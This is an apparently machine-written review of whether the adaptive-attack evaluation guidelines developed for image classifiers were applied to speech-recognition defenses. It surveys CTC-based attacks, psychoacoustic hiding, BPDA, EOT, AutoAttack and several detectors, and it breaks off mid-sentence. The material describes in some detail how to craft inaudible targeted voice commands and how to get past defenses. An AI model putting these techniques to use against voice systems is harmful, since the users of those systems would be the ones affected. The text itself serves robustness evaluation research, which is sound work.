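# Have the adversarial-robustness evaluation guidelines for image classifiers been carried over to speech recognition defenses?

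## Speech recognition, adversarial examples and the claim made in 2021

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, conference transcription and telephone surveillance systems depend on it. Neural networks now do most of the processing in ASR, and they share a weakness with image classifiers. Someone can make them give a wrong output by deliberately altering the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A defense is any change to the model or its input pipeline meant to resist or detect such inputs.

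Defenses are hard to judge because one that stops every existing attack may still fail against an attack designed to break it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out guidelines after researchers had broken many defenses, mostly for image classifiers, soon after publication. Its central advice is to test each defense with the strongest attack that can be designed against it. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), which presents a speech defense of the same name, stated that work on audio had not followed these guidelines.

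### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes how speech recognition software turns this waveform into text. The software picks out the segments that contain speech, filters out high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. From each frame it computes acoustic features, which summarize how much energy lies at which frequencies, on a scale that imitates human hearing. Engineers usually design this step by hand. A neural network then processes the frames in order and, for each frame, outputs a probability for every character. A decoder turns these probabilities into words.

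Decoding is the step with no counterpart in an image classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, explain it for DeepSpeech, a recognizer that Mozilla implemented as open software. Its alphabet holds the letters, the space and a special blank. If the likeliest characters in six successive frames are a, a, b, blank, blank, b, the decoder merges the repeats, drops the blanks and writes "abb". Many different frame sequences, or alignments, collapse to the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase $p$ is a sum over all of them:

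$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability the network assigns to alignment $\pi$'s character at frame $i$. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Training lowers this loss for the correct transcript. With the network fixed, an attacker can change the audio to lower the loss for a different transcript. To find the best phrase, a greedy decoder collapses the most likely alignment, while beam search follows many alignments at once.

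Other recognizers are built differently. Google's Lingvo has an encoder that processes the whole recording and a decoder that writes the text piece by piece. In Kaldi, an open toolkit popular with researchers, the network only estimates which speech sounds are present, and an older type of statistical model searches for the most likely word sequence.

An image classifier picks the most probable label from a fixed list, while a speech recognizer has exponentially many possible outputs, and each piece of the output depends on its neighbours. Abdullah and colleagues describe the resulting difficulties for attackers, who must optimize over all time steps together and deal with gradients that can vanish or explode when backpropagated through a recurrent network, and with a beam search that is not differentiable. Hussain and colleagues argue from such differences that a kind of defense that failed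 on images cannot be assumed to fail on speech "without careful evaluation". That seems right, and it is a reason to repeat the image field's tests on speech recognizers.

Some audio models are classifiers. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) separates speech-to-label systems, which choose among a few commands, from speech-to-text systems. An attack that works on the first kind can be much weaker on the second. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) took an attack that had forced chosen labels on a ten-word command recognizer and ran it on full-sentence recognizers. They had to give up on chosen outputs and aim for any error at all, and the attack still raised error rates by only 8 to 20 percentage points.

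### Attackers' goals and knowledge

Carlini and colleagues give the usual formal definition. For a natural input $x$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and its distance from $x$ stays within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The meaning of "wrong" is clear for a classifier but has to be defined for a transcript. Abdullah and colleagues count an untargeted attack on a recording of LOCK as successful if the recognizer writes anything else. Carlini and Wagner find such attacks mostly uninteresting, since making a system write "test sentense" for "test sentence" does little for an adversary. Hussain and colleagues therefore count an untargeted attack as successful only when more than half of the characters change.

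A targeted attack makes the speech recognizer output a transcript that the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner count it as a success only if the output matches the target exactly, with no misspellings. Abdullah and colleagues expect the difficulty to depend on the target, with LOCK easier to turn into CLOCK than into OPEN.

An attacker's knowledge of the recognizer is separate from their knowledge of the defense. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has neither, which is normal for an outsider attacking a commercial assistant. A non-adaptive attack ignores the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that comes after the defenders have fully specified their defense and that exploits knowledge of how the defense works.

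The two distinctions are easy to confuse. A researcher can run a standard white-box attack using every parameter of the recognizer and still test the defense non-adaptively, by leaving the defense out of the optimization. Carlini and colleagues consider a non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility".

### Error rates

Suppose that someone says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the recognizer writes "turn the kitten light off". Word error rate (WER) counts the substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ needed to get from one text to the other, and divides by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

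$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Two of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 40%. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters instead of words. Correcting this transcript takes three character edits, and the reference has 27 characters including spaces, so the CER is about 11%. Sentence error rate (SER) is the share of sentences with any error, which is 100% here because the only sentence has errors. The same transcript can therefore look nearly right or completely wrong, depending on the measure.

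Under a targeted attack, WER can be measured against the attacker's target or against what the speaker said. Suppose the attacker wanted "unlock the front door" and the recognizer wrote "unlock the front floor". The WER is 25% against the target and 80% against the speaker's words, so the attack narrowly missed its target but the user's command was still lost. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of WER, along with the WER on clean speech. Its undefended DeepSpeech 2 model had a WER of 10.9% on clean recordings. Under a targeted attack, the WER was 102.4% against the true words and 5.1% against the attacker's.

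WER can exceed 100% because a long wrong transcript can need more edits than the reference has words. The CER in *WaveGuard* cannot exceed 100%, because Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, but not all papers compute CER this way.

### Units of distortion

Most audio papers limit the largest change to any single sample of the waveform (the $L_\infty$ norm), and they state this limit, or budget, on one of two scales. Sixteen-bit audio stores each sample as a whole number between about −32,768 and 32,768, and Hussain and colleagues give their budgets in these units. Other software rescales the samples to run from −1 to 1. Dividing by 32,768 converts the first scale to the second, so a budget of 500 becomes about 0.015. Hussain and colleagues describe 500 as "fairly perceptible", though not loud enough to drown the speech. Żelasko and colleagues test budgets from 0.0001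 to 0.2, evidently on the −1 to 1 scale, which would be roughly 3 to 6,550 in 16-bit units.

The same change is more audible under a whisper than under a shout, so Carlini and Wagner measure relative loudness in decibels:

$$\text{dB}(x) = \max_i \, 20 \log_{10} |x_i|, \qquad \text{dB}_x(\delta) = \text{dB}(\delta) - \text{dB}(x)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered and the original waveform. If the loudest sample of the speech is 16,000 and the largest change is 500, the relative loudness is $20\log_{10}(500/16{,}000)$, or about −30 dB. More negative means quieter, and halving the perturbation takes off another 6 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

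This formula uses only the two peaks. The signal-to-noise ratio that Olivier and Raj use compares total energy, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$, so a higher number means quieter noise. (Their paper mistakenly prints the 20 inside the logarithm, but its formula for the budget is correct.) They put noise that does not disturb comprehension at about 20 dB and imperceptible noise at 30 to 40 dB, and call both thresholds approximate. The two measures can differ widely. If the speech in the example has a typical (root-mean-square) level of 2,000 and the perturbation shifts every sample by the full 500, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 12 dB, although the relative loudness is still −30 dB.

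### The attacks that defense papers borrow

Two kinds of targeted attack recur in tests of speech defenses. The older one comes from Carlini and Wagner. Given a recording $x$ and a target phrase $t$, it searches for a perturbation that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between success and quietness. The attack backpropagates gradients from the loss through the network and the feature extraction to the raw samples. Each time the search finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit $\tau$ and resumes, until it finds no further solution. On 100 recordings, with ten wrong target phrases for each, the attack succeeded every time against DeepSpeech, at a mean relative loudness of −31 dB. Each example took about an hour of computing. Random noise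 too weak to disrupt normal transcription destroyed the adversarial examples, and many defenses, including WaveGuard, exploit this fragility. But Carlini and Wagner had already shown in the same paper that an attacker can plan for it. They made examples that survived random noise, with about 10 dB more distortion, and others that survived MP3 compression, with about 15 dB more.

Psychoacoustic attacks hide the noise from listeners. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, and MP3 compression uses tables of this masking effect to choose what to discard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the tables to choose where to add noise. Their attack succeeded against Kaldi in up to 98% of cases, and their listeners transcribed the original sentences without noticing the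 hidden ones. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo in two stages. They first found a small perturbation that produced the target phrase, much as Carlini and Wagner had. They then dropped the limit on how much each audio sample could change and penalized only the energy above the masking threshold, raising the penalty whenever the attack still worked and lowering it when it failed. The attack succeeded on all their full-sentence targets. Because the second stage doesn't cap the change to individual samples, a budget of 500 or a figure in decibels is a poor guide to whether a person would hear the result.

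### What Hussain and colleagues claimed

After summarizing the guidelines for images, Hussain and colleagues write that "such defense guidelines have not been applied to the audio domain". In the same sentence, they make the milder claim that many of the ASR defenses proposed until then lacked thorough evaluations against adaptive adversaries.

The first half of the sentence is false if it means that nobody had attacked a speech defense adaptively. *WaveGuard* itself reports that Yang and colleagues tested their 2019 detector against attackers with partial knowledge of it, and that Tramèr and colleagues later judged those tests incomplete and fooled the detector every time. In a manuscript of March 2021, Żelasko and colleagues also attacked a recognizer jointly with the speech synthesizer that was meant to clean its input. Abdullah and colleagues' online table of voice defenses marks whether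 each one holds against adaptive attackers or only non-adaptive ones. So researchers in the field knew the distinction, and a few had acted on it. The milder half of the sentence is worth testing, but "thorough" covers several things, and an evaluation can do some of them without the others.

The easiest guideline to check is the use of adaptive attacks, because a paper on a speech defense either describes such an attack or does not.

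The names of those attacks reveal little about their strength. Żelasko and colleagues and Olivier and Raj both use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the loss gradient and brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget after each step. Żelasko and colleagues ran 7 steps and call their version weak, while Olivier and Raj ran 100. A defense may withstand a 7-step attack only because the attack stopped too early.

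It also matters who attacks a defense, because people who have spent months building one have little reason to want it broken. Carlini and colleagues warn them that they can easily fool themselves. Outside teams have no such stake, and in image classification they carried out many of the attacks that broke defenses.

The amount of work these evaluations take depends on shared tools. A year after *WaveGuard*, Olivier and Raj credited the progress on images largely to standardized benchmarks and baselines. They thought the lack of a practical codebase had arguably held back standard evaluation for speech until then, so they released a package of attacks.

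## What the image-classifier guidelines ask for

### Two measures of robustness

Carlini and colleagues give two formal measures of robustness. One fixes the attacker's budget and asks how badly the model can do within it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance measure, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. Papers on image classifiers usually report a simpler version called robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The other measure fixes the outcome and asks how small a change can bring it about:

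$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' \in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\right]$$

The set $A_{x,y}$ contains every successful attack on $x$, for example every input the model misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner's speech attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works, so it estimates the distance from $x$ to the nearest input in this set.

Computing either measure exactly is usually intractable, and random testing is a poor substitute. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding that input, but an attacker will search for it deliberately. Evaluators therefore run an attack and report the worst result it finds. If an attack breaks 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%, since a better attack might break some of the other 60. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a bad attack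 makes a defense look more robust than it is. Mathematical proofs can give lower bounds, but in 2019 the estimated robustness of the best heuristic defenses was often orders of magnitude better than anything researchers could prove.

Carlini and colleagues also insist that evaluations assume the attacker knows how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

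### PGD and gradient masking

PGD, the usual starting point for attacks with a fixed budget, begins at the original input, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection then clips any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, so the result stays inside the allowed region $B$. (This is the version for a limit on the largest change to any pixel.)

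All of this depends on the gradient being informative. A simple classifier might look only at a photo's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. It labels the photo "day" above 0.45 and "night" below, with more confidence the further the brightness is from 0.45. Suppose a photo has a brightness of 0.48 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.04. The gradient shows that darkening the photo raises the loss, so PGD with a step of 0.02 lowers the brightness to 0.46 and then to 0.44, where the label changes to "night".

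Now suppose a defense rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying. Anything from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.5, which is still "day", and anything just below 0.45 becomes 0.4, which is still "night". Every photo keeps its label, so the defended classifier has the same adversarial examples as the original. But a tiny change in brightness no longer changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at 0.48. An evaluator who relied on PGD would wrongly report perfect robustness.

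This is gradient masking. Random guessing would have exposed it here, because one in eight of the allowed brightness values (those from 0.44 to 0.45) gives "night". One warning sign listed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is that random search or a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, which probably means something is wrong with the gradients.

Masking can also happen when the classifier has no rounding step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant doesn't change which label scores highest, but pushes that label's probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes too small for the computer to represent and is stored as zero. They found this in a published classifier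 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The classifier had 81.3% accuracy without any attack and 79.7% under an improved PGD using cross-entropy. Their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

*Obfuscated Gradients* sorts the defenses that cause gradient masking by design into three kinds. Some have missing or incorrect gradients because of steps such as rounding. Others are randomized, so the gradient changes from run to run. The rest stack so many computations that gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof, seven relied on one of these effects. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

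### Getting the gradient back: BPDA and EOT

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Write the defended model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans the input and $f$ classifies the result. The attacker runs the real $g$ on the forward pass, so the loss is the true loss of the defended model. On the backward pass, the attacker substitutes a differentiable function that behaves like $g$. Since a cleaning step should leave its input almost unchanged, the identity function often works:

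$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the photo example, the attacker rounds 0.48 to 0.5, computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded 0.48. The value moves to 0.46 and then to 0.44, and the rounding no longer protects the classifier. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. In the 2018 experiments, using it on the forward pass as well was many times less effective or failed completely.

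Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it for a different purpose, to make images that stay adversarial when the viewpoint changes. Against a randomized defense, the attacker wants an input that fools the model on average over its random draws $r$:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{n}, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x L(f_{r_k}(x), y)$$

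At every step the attacker runs the defense $n$ times with fresh randomness, averages the $n$ gradients and moves in the average direction. With $n=1$, the attack may follow the noise in a single draw. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for this by fixing the randomness to one value and confirming that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, probably a fault in the attack.

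### The checklist

Carlini and colleagues group common mistakes by severity. They think a mistake on any item in the following table would probably invalidate an evaluation.

| What the checklist asks | Reason | What is specific to images |
|---|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and budget, and assume that the attacker knows the defense | Without these, no experiment can prove the claim wrong | The usual budgets |
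| Attack the full defense, end to end, with a suitable loss and the strongest attacks available | Existing attacks suit earlier defenses and may fail on a new one | The usual losses, which assume one label per input |
| Release code and trained models | Careful papers can still contain subtle errors, and outsiders need the code to find them | Nothing |
| Report accuracy without an attack and, if the defense rejects inputs, plot the cost of each rejection threshold | A defense that ruins normal performance may be useless | Accuracy, which assumes one label |
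| Check that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, that bigger budgets help, and that huge budgets reduce the model to guessing | A stronger attack that does worse has a fault | The level of random guessing, which depends on a fixed list of labels |
| Plot attack success against budget until it reaches 100% | With no limit the attacker can swap in a different image, so failure means a broken attack | The meaning of success |
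| Check, example by example, that the adaptive attack beats black-box, transfer and random-noise attacks | An attacker who knows more should never do worse | Nothing |
| Describe every attack and its settings | Readers can then repeat the attack and judge its strength | Nothing |

Carlini and colleagues combine attack results example by example, counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each break 50 of 100 images. If the results are listed separately, the model appears 50% robust. But if the attacks break different images, the model is not robust on any of them.

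The request for code also comes from practical experience. For *Obfuscated Gradients*, rebuilding the 2018 defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

Later items in the list include advice that applies to most evaluations, such as doubling the number of attack steps and confirming that success doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10, white-box attacks at the usual budget generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite cases that needed a million. They see few realistic situations where an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computing time is a weak reason to keep an attack short.

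The first item on the list is a warning against following it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and they expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item. They also note that the paper behind adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples made with PGD) does not satisfy every item, though the defense is one of the strongest. The list is useful for finding faults, but completing it does not prove that a defense is sound.

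### Thirteen defenses, tested adaptively and broken anyway

The guidelines' central advice, to test defenses with adaptive attacks, caught on quickly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and broke them all. One was the temporal dependency detector, a 2019 speech detector by Yang and colleagues. The defenses' original authors acknowledged that the attacks worked, except in one case where they did not reply.

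Almost all of the thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out what the new defense required. None of the successful attacks needed a new technique, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how people evaluate defenses. They claim that nobody had shown the ideas behind the thirteen defenses to work, not that the ideas are worthless.

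The main recurring theme in their attacks is simplicity. They begin with something close to plain gradient descent on the whole defense, including any preprocessing, and add complications only when that fails. Simple attacks are easier to debug. When a defense combines many components, they look for the one or two essential ones and attack those.

Much of the remaining work is in designing the loss function. Tramèr and colleagues found losses that were such poor proxies for success that even a perfect optimizer could reach the best possible value without fooling the model. Running such an attack for more steps cannot fix it, but changing its goal may help, for instance by targeting a particular wrong label. Against detectors, they often pick a natural image from another class and make the attacked image match it at an inner layer of the network, which leaves little for the detector to detect.

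The choice of optimizer also matters. One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to destroy the gradients by keeping only the $k$ largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. When a loss is hard to differentiate, a black-box attack can do better than a white-box one. The last theme is defenses combined with adversarial training. Many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to teach the model much.

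Tramèr and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the same year, Croce and Hein proposed an automated test, AutoAttack. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with poor evaluations, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients don't stop it.

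One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw scores for the labels:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $c$ is the score of the correct label, $w$ is the score of the strongest wrong label, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the rescaling that made cross-entropy fail has no effect on this loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target chosen wrong labels.

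AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses but do not claim it is the best possible attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack under fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, one such budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization loop on each input. Croce and colleagues explain that such defenses often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test handles them reliably.

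They also encourage outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and k-Winners-Take-All shows why. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, but its black-box part did much better than its gradient-based parts, which is one of the classic warning signs. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects this pattern. Restarting the black-box search 30 times lowered the figure to 7.4%. AutoAttack had correctly shown that the defense was weak, but its 18.5% was still more than double the lowest figure anyone had found at that point.

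### Testing the attack

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) distinguish these cases by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them. For each test image, they sample some altered copies well inside the perturbation budget and others at its very edge. They then replace the defended network's last layer with a new one trained to separate the inner copies from the edge copies. If it separates them perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack then has to find one, and should succeed far more often than random guessing would.

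In eleven of thirteen published evaluations (a set that partly overlaps Tramèr and colleagues'), the original attack found the planted example less than 95% of the time and so failed the test. Two of the eleven defenses had not yet been broken. For one of them, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to code that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the code and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 cut the defense's robust accuracy from about 60% to 1% or less.

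The other was a detector, and its original evaluation used an attack that ignored it. To catch this mistake, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, once with planted examples that escape the detector and once with planted examples that set it off. An attack that ignores the detector will perform poorly on at least one of these runs. Their own attack, which accounted for the detector, reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

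Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. The evaluation of EMPIR, a mixed-precision image defense, passed even though its attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true one and so sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this flaw because its planted classifier makes no mistakes.

A case from 2024 brings these tools together. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" is a defense that feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers using an operation called CrossMax. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, got similar results when they repeated this, with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the original attack code found planted examples only 60% of the time.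 So they built a stronger attack in stages:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% |
| With more random draws, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% |

The biggest drop came from removing the component that masked the gradients, attacking what was left, and then using the results against the original defense. These figures come from only 100 images and vary by two or three points between runs, but no plausible error would explain a 50-point gap.

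In the first version of the attackers' report, a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the defense's budget, and one of the defense's designers found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack and RobustBench are now the default for image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the 2019 checklist, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. BPDA and EOT still work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image clean-up steps for AI agents that read web pages. Attackers who knew about the clean-up step cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when it was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added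 noise. They averaged over only two noise draws per step.

Adaptive testing remains uneven. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of object detection, checks for signs of masked gradients but leaves a full adaptive evaluation for later. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests its new defense against two adaptive attacks, both from earlier papers. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues blamed many defense failures on this reuse of old attacks, though this defense may still hold up. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues criticize unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and they built a benchmark that ranks attacks.

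Researchers do not automatically apply this lesson, even to closely related problems. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a classifier's private training images, and some defenses work by changing the gradients that these attacks use. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers kept testing such defenses with fixed attacks, and that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered much more private information. If researchers working on image classifiers repeated this mistake years after the guidelines appeared, it would not be surprising to find it in speech recognition.

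### What would have to change for speech

Most of the reasoning behind the guidelines isn't specific to images. Carlini and colleagues consider audio the easiest other domain to compare with images, because its inputs are also long lists of mostly continuous numbers. PGD, BPDA and EOT need only a loss and a way to estimate its gradient, and for a speech recognizer that loss can be CTC.

The standard tools depend on images much more than the checklist does. AutoAttack's DLR loss needs one ranked list of label scores, whereas a CTC recognizer produces a set of character scores for every frame. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their test for networks whose last layer makes a single decision about each input, and they tell researchers with other kinds of defenses to develop their own versions. A budget of 8/255 has no obvious meaning for a waveform. An audio leaderboard with RobustBench's entry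 rules would exclude any speech defense that rounds the audio samples or adds random noise to them. Croce and colleagues thought their benchmark's principles should apply to other fields and invited specialists to extend it. They gave language processing and malware detection as examples but did not mention speech.

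## Tests with attacks that ignore the defense

The simplest way to test a speech defense is to make adversarial examples against an undefended recognizer, then turn on the defense and count how many it catches or repairs. The attack therefore doesn't take the defense into account. Many early papers on speech defenses report only this kind of test. Hussain and colleagues also used it on WaveGuard, but they ran adaptive attacks as well.

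### Compression, filtering and added noise

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) tested whether ordinary audio processing could expose adversarial examples. The attacks targeted the Speech Commands model, a small network that assigns a recording to one of a few command words. The attack method, published by Alzantot and colleagues in 2017, creates many variants of a recording with random noise, then repeatedly combines and alters those that fool the model best, so it needs no gradients. Rajaratnam and colleagues used it to make the model mistake each of ten words for each of the other nine, 20 times per pair, which gave 1,800 examples.

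Their detector processes a recording, for instance by compressing it to MP3, and raises an alarm if the model's answer changes. They scored it by recall (the share of adversarial examples caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Speex, a compression format for internet calls, was the best of six kinds of processing, with 88.5% recall and 93.7% precision. A band-pass filter, which keeps only the main frequencies of speech, caught only 40.6% of the adversarial examples. Their best combination, which raised an alarm when at least two of the six methods did, reached 91.2% recall and 93.5% precision on 900 adversarial and 900 ordinary recordings.

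The precision figure depends heavily on that even split. It implies false alarms on about 6% of ordinary recordings, so if only one recording in 1,000 were adversarial, more than 98% of the alarms would be false.

Rajaratnam and colleagues also looked at the examples that their best detector missed. The noise in these tended to be at lower frequencies, where speech is, and they concluded that an attacker could probably evade the detector by concentrating the noise there. This would be an adaptive attack, but they did not run it.

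Later that year, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested the opposite approach of adding noise. Their detector adds increasing amounts of random noise to a recording until the model's output changes, and the amount needed is the recording's score. Adversarial examples usually score lower than ordinary speech, so the detector flags recordings with low scores. The full version uses a trained classifier to combine five scores, one from noise at all frequencies and four from noise confined to a single band.

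They used the same model and attack and again generated 1,800 examples, but dropped 128 that failed to fool the model. They tested the detector on 856 of the remaining 1,672, mixed with 900 ordinary recordings. It had 93.5% recall and 91.8% precision, nearly the same as the earlier combination.

Noise flooding works only if adversarial examples are fragile, and Carlini and Wagner had already made some that survived random noise. Rajaratnam and Kalita acknowledge that their results don't necessarily show that the defense is secure against more complex attacks. Both papers cite a 2017 study in which He, Carlini and others got past combinations of weak image defenses.

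### Comparing several recognizers

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) relies on a different weakness, that an adversarial example made for one recognizer rarely fools another. In one of the paper's examples, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and DeepSpeech 0.1.0 outputs "a sight for sore eyes", as the attacker intended. Google's and Amazon's services transcribe the sentence correctly, and even DeepSpeech 0.1.1, a slightly revised version of the target, outputs "I wish you live".

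The detector runs all four recognizers and converts each transcript to a code for its pronunciation, so that "their" and "there" match. It then compares the target's transcript with each of the other three, and a classifier uses the three similarity scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial.

The test set had 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack produced 1,800 of the adversarial examples, and a black-box attack that could embed only two words produced the other 600. The detector classified 99.88% of the recordings correctly. An earlier workshop version of the paper reported 99.78%. When Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on only one of the two attacks, it still caught over 99% of the examples from the other.

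They realized that an attacker might one day fool several recognizers at once. They had no recordings that did this, so they simulated the similarity scores. To represent an example that fools DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google, they took Google's score from an ordinary recording and the other two from adversarial ones. A detector trained only on the real attacks caught between 30% and 65% of simulated examples that fooled all but one of the recognizers. Retraining on simulated examples raised accuracy to about 97%. But the simulation always leaves at least one recognizer unfooled. If an example fooled all four, its scores would look like those of ordinary speech, and no classifier based on these scores could catch it.

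How hard is it to make such an example? Zeng and colleagues tried attacking one version of DeepSpeech and then using the result as the starting point for an attack on the other version, and none of these examples fooled both. But they describe no attack on both versions at the same time. Both are open software, so an attacker could look for a single perturbation that minimizes

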